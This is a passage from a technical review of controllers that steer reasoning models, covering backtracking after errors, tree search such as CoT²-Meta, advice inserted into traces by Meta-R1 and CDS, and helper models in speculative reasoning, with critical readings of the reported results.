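After a deletion, the reasoner can make the same mistake again. In the Game of 24 example, deleting 13 + 9 = 22 returns it to 4, 9, 10 and 13, where it may choose the same sum. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds the first faulty step, keeps only the steps before it and generates the rest again. In one version, the prompt also includes a short note on what the check found and where the previous attempt went wrong, which gives the reasoner information about the mistake without including the faulty steps themselves.

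### What happens when the error stays in view

A failed attempt in the context makes the next attempt worse, even if the model has identified it as wrong. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 models problems together with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to verify each solution before writing their own. On the Game of 24, one wrong solution reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 78.3% to 41.6%. Qwen3-32B fell from 78.5% to 43.4% with one wrong solution and to 25.5% with two. The strongest models lost much less accuracy. On problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament, GPT-5 fell from 91.1% to 84.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99.4%.

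Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. On the Game of 24, Cheng and colleagues also measured how closely a new solution resembled the wrong one by counting the edits needed to turn one arithmetic expression into the other. With or without the warning, the new solutions were closer to the wrong one than solutions written from scratch were.

These drops probably overstate the effect on an average question. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that strong open models got right only some of the time, and the wrong solutions were complete answers, not unfinished traces. But a controller is most likely to intervene on questions like these.

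Cleaning up a failed attempt is less reliable than deleting it. Cheng and colleagues had models either revise a wrong solution or filter it, keeping only the steps that looked correct and useful. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-32B scored 57.6% when shown no wrong solution, 34.2% when shown one, 58.4% after filtering it and 27.0% after revising it. Revising worked better than filtering for GPT-OSS-20B on the 2025 tournament problems, where the model scored 58.6% when shown no wrong solution, 20.5% when shown one, 45.8% after filtering it and 62.2% after revising it. Both methods at least doubled the compute needed for inference. Training GPT-OSS-20B to start again whenever it rejected a solution also helped, but made it worse at using correct solutions.

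### Choosing where to cut

Deletion only works if the cut comes before the mistake, and mistakes tend to come early. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that slightly changing a correct first step to make it wrong substantially lowered final accuracy. In a geometry problem from *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model wrongly assumed that the corners of a polygon lay on one circle, then defended the assumption in its later reasoning. It reached the right answer after the software cut off the corrupted part and asked for a new derivation, but a late cut would have kept the assumption. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), when the software kept the first 75% of a wrong trace and regenerated the rest, the model tended to continue the same faulty reasoning, sometimes to a different wrong answer.

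In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a network of about 130,000 parameters to choose where to cut a failed reasoning trace so that the reasoner can continue from there. For each trace, they sampled up to eight paragraph breaks as possible cuts, had the reasoner finish the problem eight times from each, and rewarded the network for choosing cuts that more often led to the right answer. They needed no labels showing which step was wrong. The network reads hidden states from a separate 0.6-billion-parameter model instead of the reasoner's own, so it also works with other reasoners. It raised accuracy by an average of 17.2 points when used with a reasoner it wasn't trained on, compared with 18.2 points when used with the one it was trained on.

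UPTURN waits until a trace is finished, and then a second small network estimates whether the answer is right. If the answer looks wrong or is missing, UPTURN cuts the trace, adds the instruction "Resolve this concisely." as a new user message, and has the reasoner finish. Across four reasoners and six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 55.3% for 16 traces with at most one correction each, compared with 37.1% for 32 separate traces without corrections. Cutting at the learned point also did better than cutting at a random point or restarting from scratch.

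Most of this gain seems to come from the limit of 8,192 tokens per trace. With about 16,000 tokens, UPTURN's advantage fell to 5.0 and 5.3 points on the two Qwen3 reasoners, and with about 24,000 it disappeared. On a distilled DeepSeek reasoner, the advantage fell from 30.3 points to 7.0. Many of the traces counted as failures had simply run out of tokens, and an instruction to be concise helps with that whether or not the cut removes a mistake. Going back is therefore most clearly worthwhile when the reasoner doesn't have enough tokens left to continue.

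An order to check or try again can also lead the reasoner away from a correct answer. According to *ARBOR* (2026), between a sixth and a third of failing traces contained a complete correct solution before the model began another attempt. The model rarely returned to that solution, and most of these traces ended with a wrong answer or ran out of budget. Most new attempts occurred in traces that ended correctly, so they aren't harmful in general. But the software should save the current answer before it orders a check, so that the controller can restore it if the check goes badly.

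### Backtrack or restart with 10,000 tokens left

Suppose the controller has 10,000 tokens left and a saved point halfway through the problem. A backtrack uses 5,000 tokens, so the controller can try two. If the saved point is sound, meaning the reasoner can still reach the right answer from there, each backtrack succeeds 40% of the time. If it isn't, both fail. A restart uses all 10,000 tokens and succeeds 50% of the time.

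With a sound saved point, the chance that at least one backtrack succeeds is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. If q is the probability that the point is sound, backtracking succeeds with probability 0.64q. It beats the restart when:

0.64q > 0.50, so q > 0.78

Both attempts start from the same saved point, so if that point is bad, both fail. It would therefore be wrong to multiply each attempt's 40% by q and then combine the attempts as if they were independent, which gives a threshold of 0.73.

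The calculation assumes that two attempts from a sound point are independent. If the second succeeds only 20% of the time after the first has failed, the combined chance of success falls from 64% to 52%, and q has to exceed 0.96. The calculation also assumes that the controller can recognise a right answer. If it can't, it must pick one of the two answers at random, which is right at most 40% of the time, so restarting is always better.

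Recognition of right answers is imperfect even in mathematics. When the small network in UPTURN chose one answer from the 32 uncorrected traces, it was right on 52.0% of questions, while at least one trace was right on 53.5%. With the 16 traces left after corrections, the network was right on 63.0% of questions, while at least one trace was right on 71.3%. The corrections therefore produced right answers that the network often failed to choose.

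A saved point can also be unsound even if it contains no errors. In the Game of 24, for example, correct arithmetic can leave 4, 10 and 22, which cannot be combined to make 24. When Zhu and colleagues resumed failed traces from the last valid step, some failed on every continuation. A controller that treats "no error so far" as "sound" will therefore overestimate q and backtrack too often.

With a larger budget of 15,000 tokens, the controller could backtrack once and still have enough tokens to restart if that fails. This plan succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.2q. Three backtracks from the same point would succeed with probability 0.784q, which is higher only if q is above 0.86. The controller should therefore backtrack once and then restart, unless it is very confident in the saved point.

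The better default also varies by model. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) compared continuing with restarting on recent commercial models, at seven points in the budget. The table gives the average number of solved trials lost by making the wrong choice for the next block of reasoning, so lower is better. R-DE is a rule from the same work that chooses between the two each time:

| Model | Always continue | Always restart | R-DE |
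| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9.74 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.14 | 3.62 | 2.29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 1.19 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.14 | 1.38 |

Always restarting worked better than always continuing for Muse Spark and GPT-5.5, and the reverse was true for the other two models. The adaptive rule beat both fixed choices on three of the four models, but only by about one trial or less. For Muse Spark, always restarting would have done better than the adaptive rule.

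### Going back or sampling in parallel

A developer can use the same compute to sample several traces and choose among them instead of correcting one. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, using hard Sudoku puzzles and CountDown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target number varies. They trained small models from scratch, some on written searches that included dead ends and returns, and others on solutions alone. The models trained on solutions sampled many answers in parallel and got credit if any was right. At equal compute, backtracking did better on Sudoku and parallel sampling did better on CountDown.

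Qin and colleagues found that the backtracking model for CountDown had copied the inefficient search in its training data. That search solved 57% of the CountDown puzzles and 98% of the Sudokus, which may partly explain the different results. The models also had only 17 and 38 million parameters. More importantly, they backtracked by writing more text, so every dead end stayed in the context and made later tokens take more compute. The result is therefore weak evidence against a controller that deletes dead ends.

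Larger models show a similar weakness. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that voting over separate attempts worked better than a chain of attempts in which each one could see earlier answers. Once the models had an earlier answer to look at, they reasoned much less and sometimes repeated that answer word for word. The length of the context wasn't the main problem, since Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.2% of programming problems with 32,000 tokens of unrelated code in its context and 62.2% without it.

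Precise feedback reduced this problem. When Gu and colleagues gave the models the errors from every test, including the hidden ones used for scoring, the chained attempts did as well as the separate ones for two of three models. A real controller wouldn't have the hidden tests, so this result is an upper limit on how much feedback can help.

Whether backtracking helps also depends on the type of question. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that a backtracking style of reasoning hurt performance on factual questions and improved it on arithmetic with altered rules. A model that doesn't know a date probably won't recall it by reconsidering.

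### CoT²-Meta: a controller over a tree of traces

Tree search combines the two approaches by keeping several partial traces and choosing which one to extend. *CoT²-Meta* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that does this and needs no training. Each node in the tree holds one step of reasoning, and the path from the root to a node is a partial trace. To backtrack, the controller chooses a different node to extend. The software builds the reasoner's input from that node's path alone, so the input leaves out the abandoned branch.

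To extend a trace, the reasoner writes up to three possible next steps: one that continues directly, one that breaks the problem into parts and one that checks the work so far. The controller then needs to know which branches are promising. Many tree searches use a process reward model, which is a model trained to score individual steps instead of final answers. CoT²-Meta instead prompts the same language model to give each step three scores between 0 and 1. Sem measures whether the step fits the problem, Log whether it is logically coherent, and Fix whether it detects or corrects an earlier mistake. The score for step i, and the process score for a trace of T steps, are:

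rᵢ = 0.2·Semᵢ + 0.5·Logᵢ + 0.3·Fixᵢ

v_proc = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

The model also gives its confidence in the trace as a whole, v_out. The combined value is:

v = 0.4·v_out + 0.6·v_proc

The controller chooses the next node n to extend by the highest score:

Score(n) = v(n) + 1.25 · √(log(N + 1) / (vis(n) + 1))

N is the number of selections so far, and vis(n) is the number of times the controller has visited node n. As in LinUCB, the second term is a bonus for options the controller has tried less often. Suppose the controller has made seven selections. A branch with a value of 0.80 and four visits scores 0.80 + 0.81 = 1.61, while a branch with a value of 0.60 and one visit scores 0.60 + 1.27 = 1.87. The controller therefore extends the second branch, despite its lower value.

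It has five actions:

| Action | When the controller uses it | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expand | The branch has the highest selection score | The reasoner writes new steps |
| Prune | v is below 0.35 | The software drops the branch |
| Repair | The branch survives pruning but has a step scoring below 0.5 | The reasoner rewrites everything from the first such step |
| Stop | v is at least 0.90 | The system returns the answer |
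| Abstain | No branch is trustworthy enough when the budget runs out | The system gives no answer or uses a fallback |

A trace without mistakes has nothing to correct, so it may get a Fix score of zero. If every step is perfect on the other two measures, the process score is then 0.7. Even with full confidence, the combined value is 0.4 + 0.42 = 0.82, which is too low to stop. Taken literally, the formula lets the system stop early only if the trace contains corrections or the scoring model scores Fix above zero when no corrections were needed.

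The budget is also small for a tree search. The main tests allow 16 model calls per problem, including the calls for scoring. If one expansion produces three new steps, and each step needs a generation call, a scoring call and a confidence call, the expansion uses nine calls. The budget would then run out during the second expansion, leaving few options to compare with the selection formula.

Ma and colleagues compared the system with a single ordinary chain, 16 sampled chains (Best-of-16), a plain tree search (Tree of Thoughts) and ReST-MCTS, a tree search guided by step scores. All used a model that they call "Claude-4.5", with the multi-step methods limited to the same number of calls. For MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from, they report two conflicting sets of results:

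| Method | MATH, main results | MATH, scaling test | GPQA | BBEH | Tokens in scaling test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single chain | 78.5% | 50.2% | 74.2% | 65.4% | 1,929 |
| Best-of-16 | 84.2% | 62.1% | 79.6% | 68.9% | 9,472 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 87.4% | 68.7% | 83.5% | 71.2% | 6,470 |
| ReST-MCTS | 89.2% | 74.2% | 85.2% | 73.8% | 13,990 |
| CoT²-Meta | 92.8% | 77.1% | 90.4% | 75.8% | 5,280 |

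CoT²-Meta has the highest score in every column, by 2.0 to 5.2 points. But its accuracy on MATH is 92.8% in one set of results and 77.1% in the other, although both used a budget of 16 calls and an average of 5,280 tokens. The single chain's accuracy differs by 28 points between the two sets. The scaling test used 500 problems, but a different selection of problems is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

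The token counts are also doubtful. CoT²-Meta averaged 3,820 input tokens over about 15 calls, or roughly 250 per call, but a single chain used 1,244 input tokens in its only call. Every call has to include the problem, so the count probably leaves out repeated input. These figures therefore can't show that the methods use the same total computation, even if they make the same number of calls.

The baselines also look weak for the model. "Claude-4.5" could mean Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, so no single published score from Anthropic would be a fair comparison. But Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, scored more than 92% on MATH-500 without a controller. One likely cause of the low baselines is that Ma and colleagues limited each generation to 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room for long reasoning. With a larger limit, the model might have achieved some of CoT²-Meta's gain without the controller.

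The ablations use the higher set of scores:

| Version | MATH | GPQA | BBEH | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 92.8% | 90.4% | 75.8% | 5,280 |
| No tree | 78.5% | 74.2% | 65.4% | 1,929 |
| No step scoring | 86.5% | 82.3% | 69.3% | 6,120 |
| No pruning | 88.2% | 84.1% | 71.3% | 9,850 |
| Process score only | 89.5% | 86.2% | 72.5% | 5,840 |
| Confidence only | 87.8% | 84.5% | 70.1% | 6,430 |
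| Repair every branch | 88.5% | 85.3% | 71.8% | 8,920 |

The version without the tree makes one call and has exactly the same scores as the single chain, so it has lost the whole controller along with the tree. Removing the tree seems to have the largest effect, but that effect can't be attributed to the tree alone. In the other rows, which are more useful, the process score alone does better than confidence alone on all three benchmarks, and combining the two does better still.

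The most informative test is of repair, on the 500 problems from the scaling test. Selective repair fixed 42.5% of the wrong traces it was used on and spoiled 11.6% of the right ones. Repairing every surviving trace fixed 18.2% and spoiled 31.4%. By the break-even rule for interventions, selective repair helps if more than 21% of the traces it changes are wrong, while repairing everything helps only if more than 63% are wrong. Final accuracy was 73.4% without repair, 74.8% with repair of everything and 77.1% with selective repair. When Ma and colleagues used the same number of tokens for extra branches instead, accuracy was 74.6%. Selective repair therefore beat extra branches by 2.5 points, or about 12 problems, which is modest but more believable than the large gains over a single chain.

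Abstaining helped similarly when the system passed the problem on. With a confidence threshold of 0.6, the system handed 20% of the problems to a vote among 16 new chains, and accuracy rose from 77.1% to 79.1%. A threshold of 0.8 doubled the share of problems passed on but added only another 0.3 points. Of the 115 problems that the system failed without this fallback, Ma and colleagues attributed 11 to pruning a good branch and 67 to the limits of the underlying model, which better branch selection can't fix if no branch contains the solution.

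### Actions that an agent can't take back

All these methods assume that deleting text undoes the step. That is true of reasoning but not of an agent that uses tools. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, write an agent's run as a sequence:

(o₀, a₁, o₁, …, a_k, o_k)

Each a is an action, such as a model call or a tool call, and each o is what the agent observes afterwards. A controller can delete a₃ and o₃ from the context, but if a₃ sent an email, the email remains sent, and an agent with no record of it may send another. The software should therefore delete faulty reasoning but keep a record of every action whose effects remain. It also needs a separate way to reverse those effects, such as restoring a saved copy of a file or cancelling an order.

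Backtracking is easy when the tools only read data, because a wrong turn changes nothing outside the trace and wastes only compute. *KG-Reasoner* (2026) trains a model to search a graph of facts with a retrieval tool that has a "backtrack" setting. If the model has followed the path 1 → 2 → 4 → 5 and finds that entity 5 leads nowhere, the tool returns it to entity 4 to choose another neighbour, and then to entity 2 if necessary.

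Vasudev and colleagues tested a system that undoes an agent's actions, and it lowered one agent's success rate, so undoing an action doesn't always help even when it is possible. Mistakes in those tasks did no lasting damage, so the results don't show how well a controller handles payments, deletions or messages. Measurements of that seem to be lacking.

For irreversible actions, the controller has to intervene before the tool call. Suppose a correct action is worth 1, a wrong one does 20 units of damage, and 3% of the agent's proposed actions are wrong. A check has an overhead of 0.02, catches half of the wrong actions and mistakenly blocks 5% of the right ones. On average, it prevents 0.015 × 20 = 0.30 in damage and loses 0.02 + 0.97 × 0.05 ≈ 0.07, so it is worth running. If the agent could undo a wrong action at a loss of 0.1, the same check would prevent only 0.0015 in damage and would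 not be worth running. A single threshold for all tool calls would therefore be a poor choice, because the controller should check a payment on much weaker evidence of error than a search.

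## Passing guidance to the reasoner so that it is used

Deleting a faulty step doesn't tell the reasoner what to do instead. For that, the controller has to send guidance in a form that the reasoner will read and act on. It can use three channels:

| Channel | How it works | Access it needs | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new prompt between turns | The software ends the reasoner's turn and sends the guidance in the next request | An ordinary request | The reasoner has to pick up its earlier work again from the prompt |
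| Text in the trace | The software adds the guidance to the unfinished reasoning, and the reasoner continues from there | A trace that the software can pause and add to | Most reasoners have no training in taking instructions from their own trace |
| Settings | The software sets an effort level, a step limit or a token limit | Whatever settings the interface offers | A setting carries no information about what went wrong |

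SOMA adds reminders to the reasoning trace, and ACTS, a trained controller, adds steering phrases to it. UPTURN sends its one instruction as a user message. Software can enforce a token limit, but the reasoner may exceed a step limit that appears only in the prompt.

### Meta-R1: advice inside the trace

*Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combines all three channels. Its reasoners are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The controller is a much smaller chat model, with 1.5 billion parameters in the basic version and 3 billion in the Pro version.

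Before the reasoning starts, the controller rates the problem as easy, medium or difficult and rewrites it as a list of known facts, goals and constraints. The rating determines the step limit and the style of reasoning, which can be an ordinary chain of thought, a terse one or an answer without thinking. The rewritten problem and the chosen style go into the reasoner's first prompt.

While the reasoner works, the software takes its output in chunks of five paragraphs and measures how often certain keywords appear:

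ρ(C, T) = N(C, T) / |C|

N(C, T) is how many times words from list T occur in chunk C, and |C| is the chunk's length in tokens. The "factual" list includes "let", "theorem", "therefore" and the equals sign. The "thinking" list includes "wait", "but", "maybe" and "alternatively". If ρ is above 0.006 for the factual list, the controller checks the chunk for factual errors. If ρ is above 0.003 for the thinking list, the controller checks for errors of strategy. After more than five chunks without a check, it checks for both kinds of error.

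These thresholds are so low that the trigger probably filters out very little. Three factual keywords in a chunk of 400 tokens trigger the factual check, and five paragraphs of algebra will nearly always contain three equals signs. The trigger may also pick the wrong check. The published rule lists the factual check first, so a program that applies the conditions in order would never check a chunk full of equations for strategy errors, however often the reasoner wrote "wait". The combined check would rarely run either, because each factual check restarts the count.

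To check a chunk, the controller reads it along with its own rewritten version of the problem. The factual check covers wrong calculations, misused theorems, broken constraints and contradictions. The strategic check covers lack of progress, repetition and frequent changes of approach. The prompt tells the controller to approve the chunk unless it finds a clear violation, which should limit false alarms. But with only five paragraphs to read, the controller can't detect a longer loop or a contradiction with earlier work. If it left a constraint out of the rewritten problem, it will also miss any step that breaks that constraint, such as 13 + 9 = 22 in the Game of 24.

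When the controller finds an error, it writes advice that describes the error and suggests a correction. If x has to be positive and the reasoner has tried x = −2, for example, the advice points out the broken constraint and suggests testing only values that satisfy it. The software then inserts the advice one token at a time. For the k-th token of the advice, a_k, it replaces the reasoner's own probabilities with:

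P′(x) = 1 if x = a_k, and 0 otherwise

The reasoner's own predictions have no effect until the advice ends, and then it continues normally. Pasting all the advice into the trace at once would give the same result and should be much faster, because models read text faster than they write it. *Speculative Thinking* (Yang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model took 0.15 seconds to read 250 tokens and 0.09 seconds to write one.

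A tag marks each piece of advice as factual, strategic or general. The reasoner's system prompt explains these tags, so the reasoner can distinguish the advice from its own reasoning. The prompt also instructs the reasoner to act on the advice immediately, without acknowledging it, and to start again only if the advice requires it.

The step limit is 30 chunks (150 paragraphs) for medium problems and 40 chunks (200 paragraphs) for difficult ones. When the reasoner reaches it, the software inserts a sentence to mark the end of the thinking and then closes the reasoning, so the reasoner has to answer.

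Dong and colleagues tested the system on GSM8K, AIME 2024 and MATH-500. The averages were:

| Reasoner | Controller | Accuracy | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 billion | None | 84.0% | 5,691 |
| 14 billion | Meta-R1 | 85.7% | 3,831 |
| 14 billion | Meta-R1 Pro | 87.0% | 3,941 |
| 32 billion | None | 87.4% | 4,588 |
| 32 billion | Meta-R1 | 88.2% | 3,302 |
| 32 billion | Meta-R1 Pro | 89.5% | 3,478 |

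Token use therefore fell by 24% to 33%. The abstract reports a much larger reduction, "to" between 15.7% and 32.7%, but the results show that "to" should be "by". The abstract also reports an improvement of up to 27.3% over other methods. This is the relative difference between scores of 70.0% and 55.0% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, where the lower score came from a method that trains the reasoner to write less. The best alternatives came much closer. With the 14-billion-parameter reasoner, for example, a method that trains it to stop early averaged 84.7% with 3,194 tokens.

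The ablations with the same reasoner show what the advice contributed:

| Version | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No controller | 94.2% | 2,129 | 93.5% | 3,844 |
| Full Meta-R1 | 95.9% | 691 | 94.5% | 2,903 |
| No planning | 95.7% | 983 | 94.2% | 3,307 |
| No checks or advice | 94.5% | 650 | 93.8% | 2,770 |
| No step limit | 95.8% | 971 | 94.4% | 3,096 |

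Without the checks and advice, the traces were even shorter, so the saving in tokens came from the planning and the step limit. Together, the checks and advice raised accuracy by 1.4 points on GSM8K and 0.7 on MATH-500, which is three or four problems out of 500. With the 14-billion-parameter reasoner, replacing the 3-billion-parameter controller with a 7-billion one didn't improve accuracy, and a 14-billion one added only 0.1 points. This may be entirely because both benchmarks leave little room for improvement, but the reasoner may also have made little use of the larger controllers' better advice. The ablation can't settle this, because it removes the checks and the advice together. Inserting advice written for a different problem would have shown whether the content mattered.

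### Cognitive Demand Steering: guidance in structured fields

*Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Scoville, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, CDS, that sends guidance to the reasoner as a new prompt in each round. CDS needs no training or access to hidden reasoning, so it works with commercial models. The same model plays every role, including the reasoner's.

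CDS first scores the problem from 0 to 5 on 16 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science, and keeps the four highest. In each round, one model call assesses the work so far. It estimates the uncertainty and the risks of looping and contradiction, and lists missing information and points to verify. Another call estimates how much of each demand remains. A formula turns these estimates into an effort score:

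E = 0.45 · max(d) + 0.25 · mean(d) + 0.15 · 5u + 0.15 · 5r

Here d is the remaining demands, u is the uncertainty and r is the risk of looping or contradiction, with u and r between 0 and 1. If the remaining demands are 4, 3, 2 and 1, with u = 0.6 and r = 0.2, the score is 1.8 + 0.625 + 0.45 + 0.15 = 3.025, which gives effort level 3. The largest demand has the most weight, so one unsolved difficulty keeps the effort high. According to the main text, the system rounds the score down, so it reaches the top level, 5, only if every quantity is at its maximum. The pseudocode rounds to the nearest level.

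The controller then fills in a form with fields for one concrete next action, the missing information, the checks to perform and any constraints on style. The software adds the effort level, a maximum number of new steps, a limit on branches and a verification mode. The reasoner receives all of this as text in its prompt, so the step limit is only a request, unlike the one in Meta-R1.

Scoville and colleagues tested CDS on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, with up to 12 rounds per problem. The average scores were:

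| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | 66.7% | 55.8% | 48.9% |
| Chain of thought | 69.9% | 70.0% | 68.2% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 81.1% | 73.3% | 59.1% |
| Meta-Reasoner, dynamic | 81.8% | 77.1% | 69.4% |
| CDS without demand tracking | 83.9% | 78.7% | 70.9% |
| CDS | 84.2% | 79.2% | 71.8% |

CDS's gains over asking the model directly are not a fair measure of the method, because GPT-5.4 scored only 41.2% on MATH-500 when asked directly, less than half of Qwen3-8B's score without a controller. CDS's lead of 2.1 to 2.4 points over Meta-Reasoner is more credible.

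The structured part of the guidance seems to matter very little. The version without demand tracking, which skips the 16 scores and everything based on them and always uses the highest effort level, scored only 0.3 to 0.9 points lower. With GPT-5.4, the whole difference comes from four AIME problems, and the simpler version did slightly better on the other five benchmarks combined. Scoville and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler version may perform about as well with fewer tokens, and that the extra model calls add considerable overhead.

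Most of the guidance also arrived before the reasoner had begun reasoning. With Gemini, about 96% of the 1,813 problems ended after one round, in which the controller had seen only the question. Only roughly 70 problems went to later rounds, but CDS solved about 200 more problems than an ordinary chain of thought did, so most of the gain must come from the first prompt. Most of AutoMR's benefit similarly came from reading the question.

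Later guidance did sometimes help. In one programming problem, the task was to find the fewest moves needed to swap two pieces on a network without a collision. The reasoner chose a textbook algorithm that finds two separate routes, and its estimated uncertainty fell almost to zero. In the fourth round, the assessment found networks on which this algorithm fails because the pieces have to follow each other along a shared path before they can pass. The estimated uncertainty rose to 0.8, and the reasoner dropped the algorithm and eventually found a correct one.

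### When the helper solves part of the problem

An instruction such as "check the last step" leaves the reasoner to solve the problem itself. Other guidance, like the strategies that Meta-Reasoner writes during a task, can raise accuracy by supplying part of the solution.

Wen and colleagues designed MetaCtrl to avoid this. Its controller can only choose from fixed sentences that contain nothing about the problem, such as "Let's keep only the essential derivation, avoid repetition, and proceed efficiently." The instruction to stop is also a sentence, and the reasoner can write a short conclusion before its thinking ends. Meta-R1 gives more specific advice, which can identify a mistake and suggest how to correct it. CDS can give even more detailed guidance. In one example, the next action was to replace 1/z with the conjugate of z divided by 16, simplify, take the real part and find its maximum.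 This is most of a solution, although it comes from the same model rather than a stronger one.

Speculative Thinking, the system that Yang and colleagues built, does use a stronger model. A small reasoner writes most of the trace, and a larger one writes the next few tokens in three situations:

- The small model begins a paragraph with a sentence of agreement or doubt, containing a word such as "yes" or "wait".
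- A new paragraph mentions verifying or double-checking.
- The number of doubting sentences passes a limit. The software then also inserts a sentence suggesting a check for wrong steps.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoner and a 14-billion-parameter helper, the results were:

| Benchmark | Reasoner alone | Reasoner with helper | Helper alone | Share of text from helper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
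| AIME 2022–2024 | 25.6% | 33.3% | 60.0% | 18% |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.8% | 38.9% | 57.1% | 15% |
| MATH-500 | 83.2% | 89.0% | 93.8% | 19% |
| AMC 2023 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 95.0% | 19% |

On the two hardest benchmarks, the helper wrote 15% to 18% of the text and closed about 22% of the gap between the two models. This is roughly what one would expect if the gain were proportional to the amount of text the helper wrote. On the two easier benchmarks, it closed about half the gap, so a little help in the right places may have a larger effect there.

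The helper wrote a larger share of the text when the reasoner was an ordinary chat model. Yang and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a 32-billion-parameter helper, which raised its MATH-500 score from 74.0% to 81.8% but wrote 44% of the text. The helper's ability matters, since AIME accuracy fell from 7.8% to 6.7% with a 1.5-billion-parameter helper that wrote 54% of the text.

*SpecReason* (2025) addresses the opposite problem, a large model that is accurate but slow. A 1.5-billion-parameter model drafts each step, and QwQ-32B scores the draft from 0 to 9. If the score is 7 or more, the software keeps the draft. Otherwise the software deletes it, and QwQ-32B writes the step instead. Scoring takes about as long as writing one or two tokens, because QwQ-32B only has to read the draft and produce a single digit.

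This made reasoning 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast as using QwQ-32B alone. The small model wrote 80.0% of the steps on MATH-500, 40.8% on AIME and 44.4% on GPQA Diamond, so on the harder tests the large model, which was meant to supervise, wrote most of the steps. Raising the threshold from 3 to 7 made the large model write a larger share. On a sample of AIME problems, this raised accuracy from 22.9% to 40.5% and the time per problem from 109 to 262 seconds.

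The pair also did better than QwQ-32B alone, by 1.0% to 9.9%. *SpecReason* attributes this to scoring each step, which adds a structured check to the model's own reflection. The 8,192-token limit may be another reason, since QwQ-32B tends to write long traces and a pair that wrote shorter steps would finish more traces within it.

These systems can be a good use of compute, but their results are not evidence that a controller's guidance works. Such evidence would require a strong controller to improve the reasoner without supplying any of the solution, which is the goal of MetaCtrl.

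### Whether reasoners use what they are given

A reasoner can also fail to benefit from the right text when it is already in its trace. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested this on 15 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They inserted text from elsewhere into a trace, let the model finish, and checked the answer.

One test measures whether a model can recover from misleading reasoning inserted into its trace. Li and Goyal took problems that a model could solve and cut off its correct trace at the start or after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length. They then added the first fifth of the same model's reasoning about a different problem. To answer correctly, the model had to abandon the inserted reasoning and return to the original problem.

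The other test measures whether a model can build on correct reasoning. It uses problems that the model solved at most once in eight attempts. The trace begins with the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning, and the weaker model has to finish it. The guides were DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B. Five of the 15 models were too good for this test, because they failed too few problems. Results for some of the models on mathematics, using the same problems for each, were:

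| Reasoner | Average benchmark score | Right answers after a misleading insertion | Right answers after a correct insertion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 6.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% | 8.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3% | 69.8% | 9.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 71.8% | not tested |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | not tested |

Every model solved all the problems in the recovery test when nothing was inserted. After a misleading insertion, the average solve rate fell to 74.9% in mathematics and 59.1% in programming. The best solver was among the worst at recovering, and one of the smallest models recovered nearly every time. On harder problems, chosen separately for each model, recovery rates in mathematics ranged from 18.5% to 74.6%.

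Unlike these insertions, a controller's bad advice would usually be a sentence or two about the right problem, so it would disrupt the trace less but be harder to recognise as wrong. Cheng and colleagues' results with wrong solutions to the same problem suggest that bad text can still do harm when it is relevant.

The results for correct insertions are less encouraging for controllers. No model solved more than 9.2% of the shared mathematics problems, and the models had sometimes solved such problems without help. Qwen3-1.7B, which learned from the outputs of Qwen3-235B, a model in the same family, gained no more from that model's reasoning than from the other guides'. On problems chosen separately for each model, the models solved 26.7% on average, but 18.6% of the inserted texts already contained the right answer. Even when given the answer, the models often rejected it and went on to a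 wrong one. In programming, success ranged from 20.9% to 47.3%, but most of the inserted reasoning already contained the answer.

This seems to conflict with Speculative Thinking, where small models benefited from a larger model's text. The results probably differ because of the problems chosen and how long the help lasted. Li and Goyal chose problems that the weaker model almost never solved and left it to finish alone. In Speculative Thinking, the small model was capable of solving many of the problems, and the larger model intervened repeatedly. A hint is most likely to work when the reasoner can already do the remaining steps.

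The position of an insertion also matters. Misleading text did the most damage at the very start of the trace, before the model had written anything. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original trace, in which models tend to restate the question, average recovery rose above 83.5% for every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B, which stayed below 60%. It is therefore safer to insert guidance only after the reasoner has restated the problem. MetaCtrl's controller likewise never intervenes before the reasoner has written its first step.

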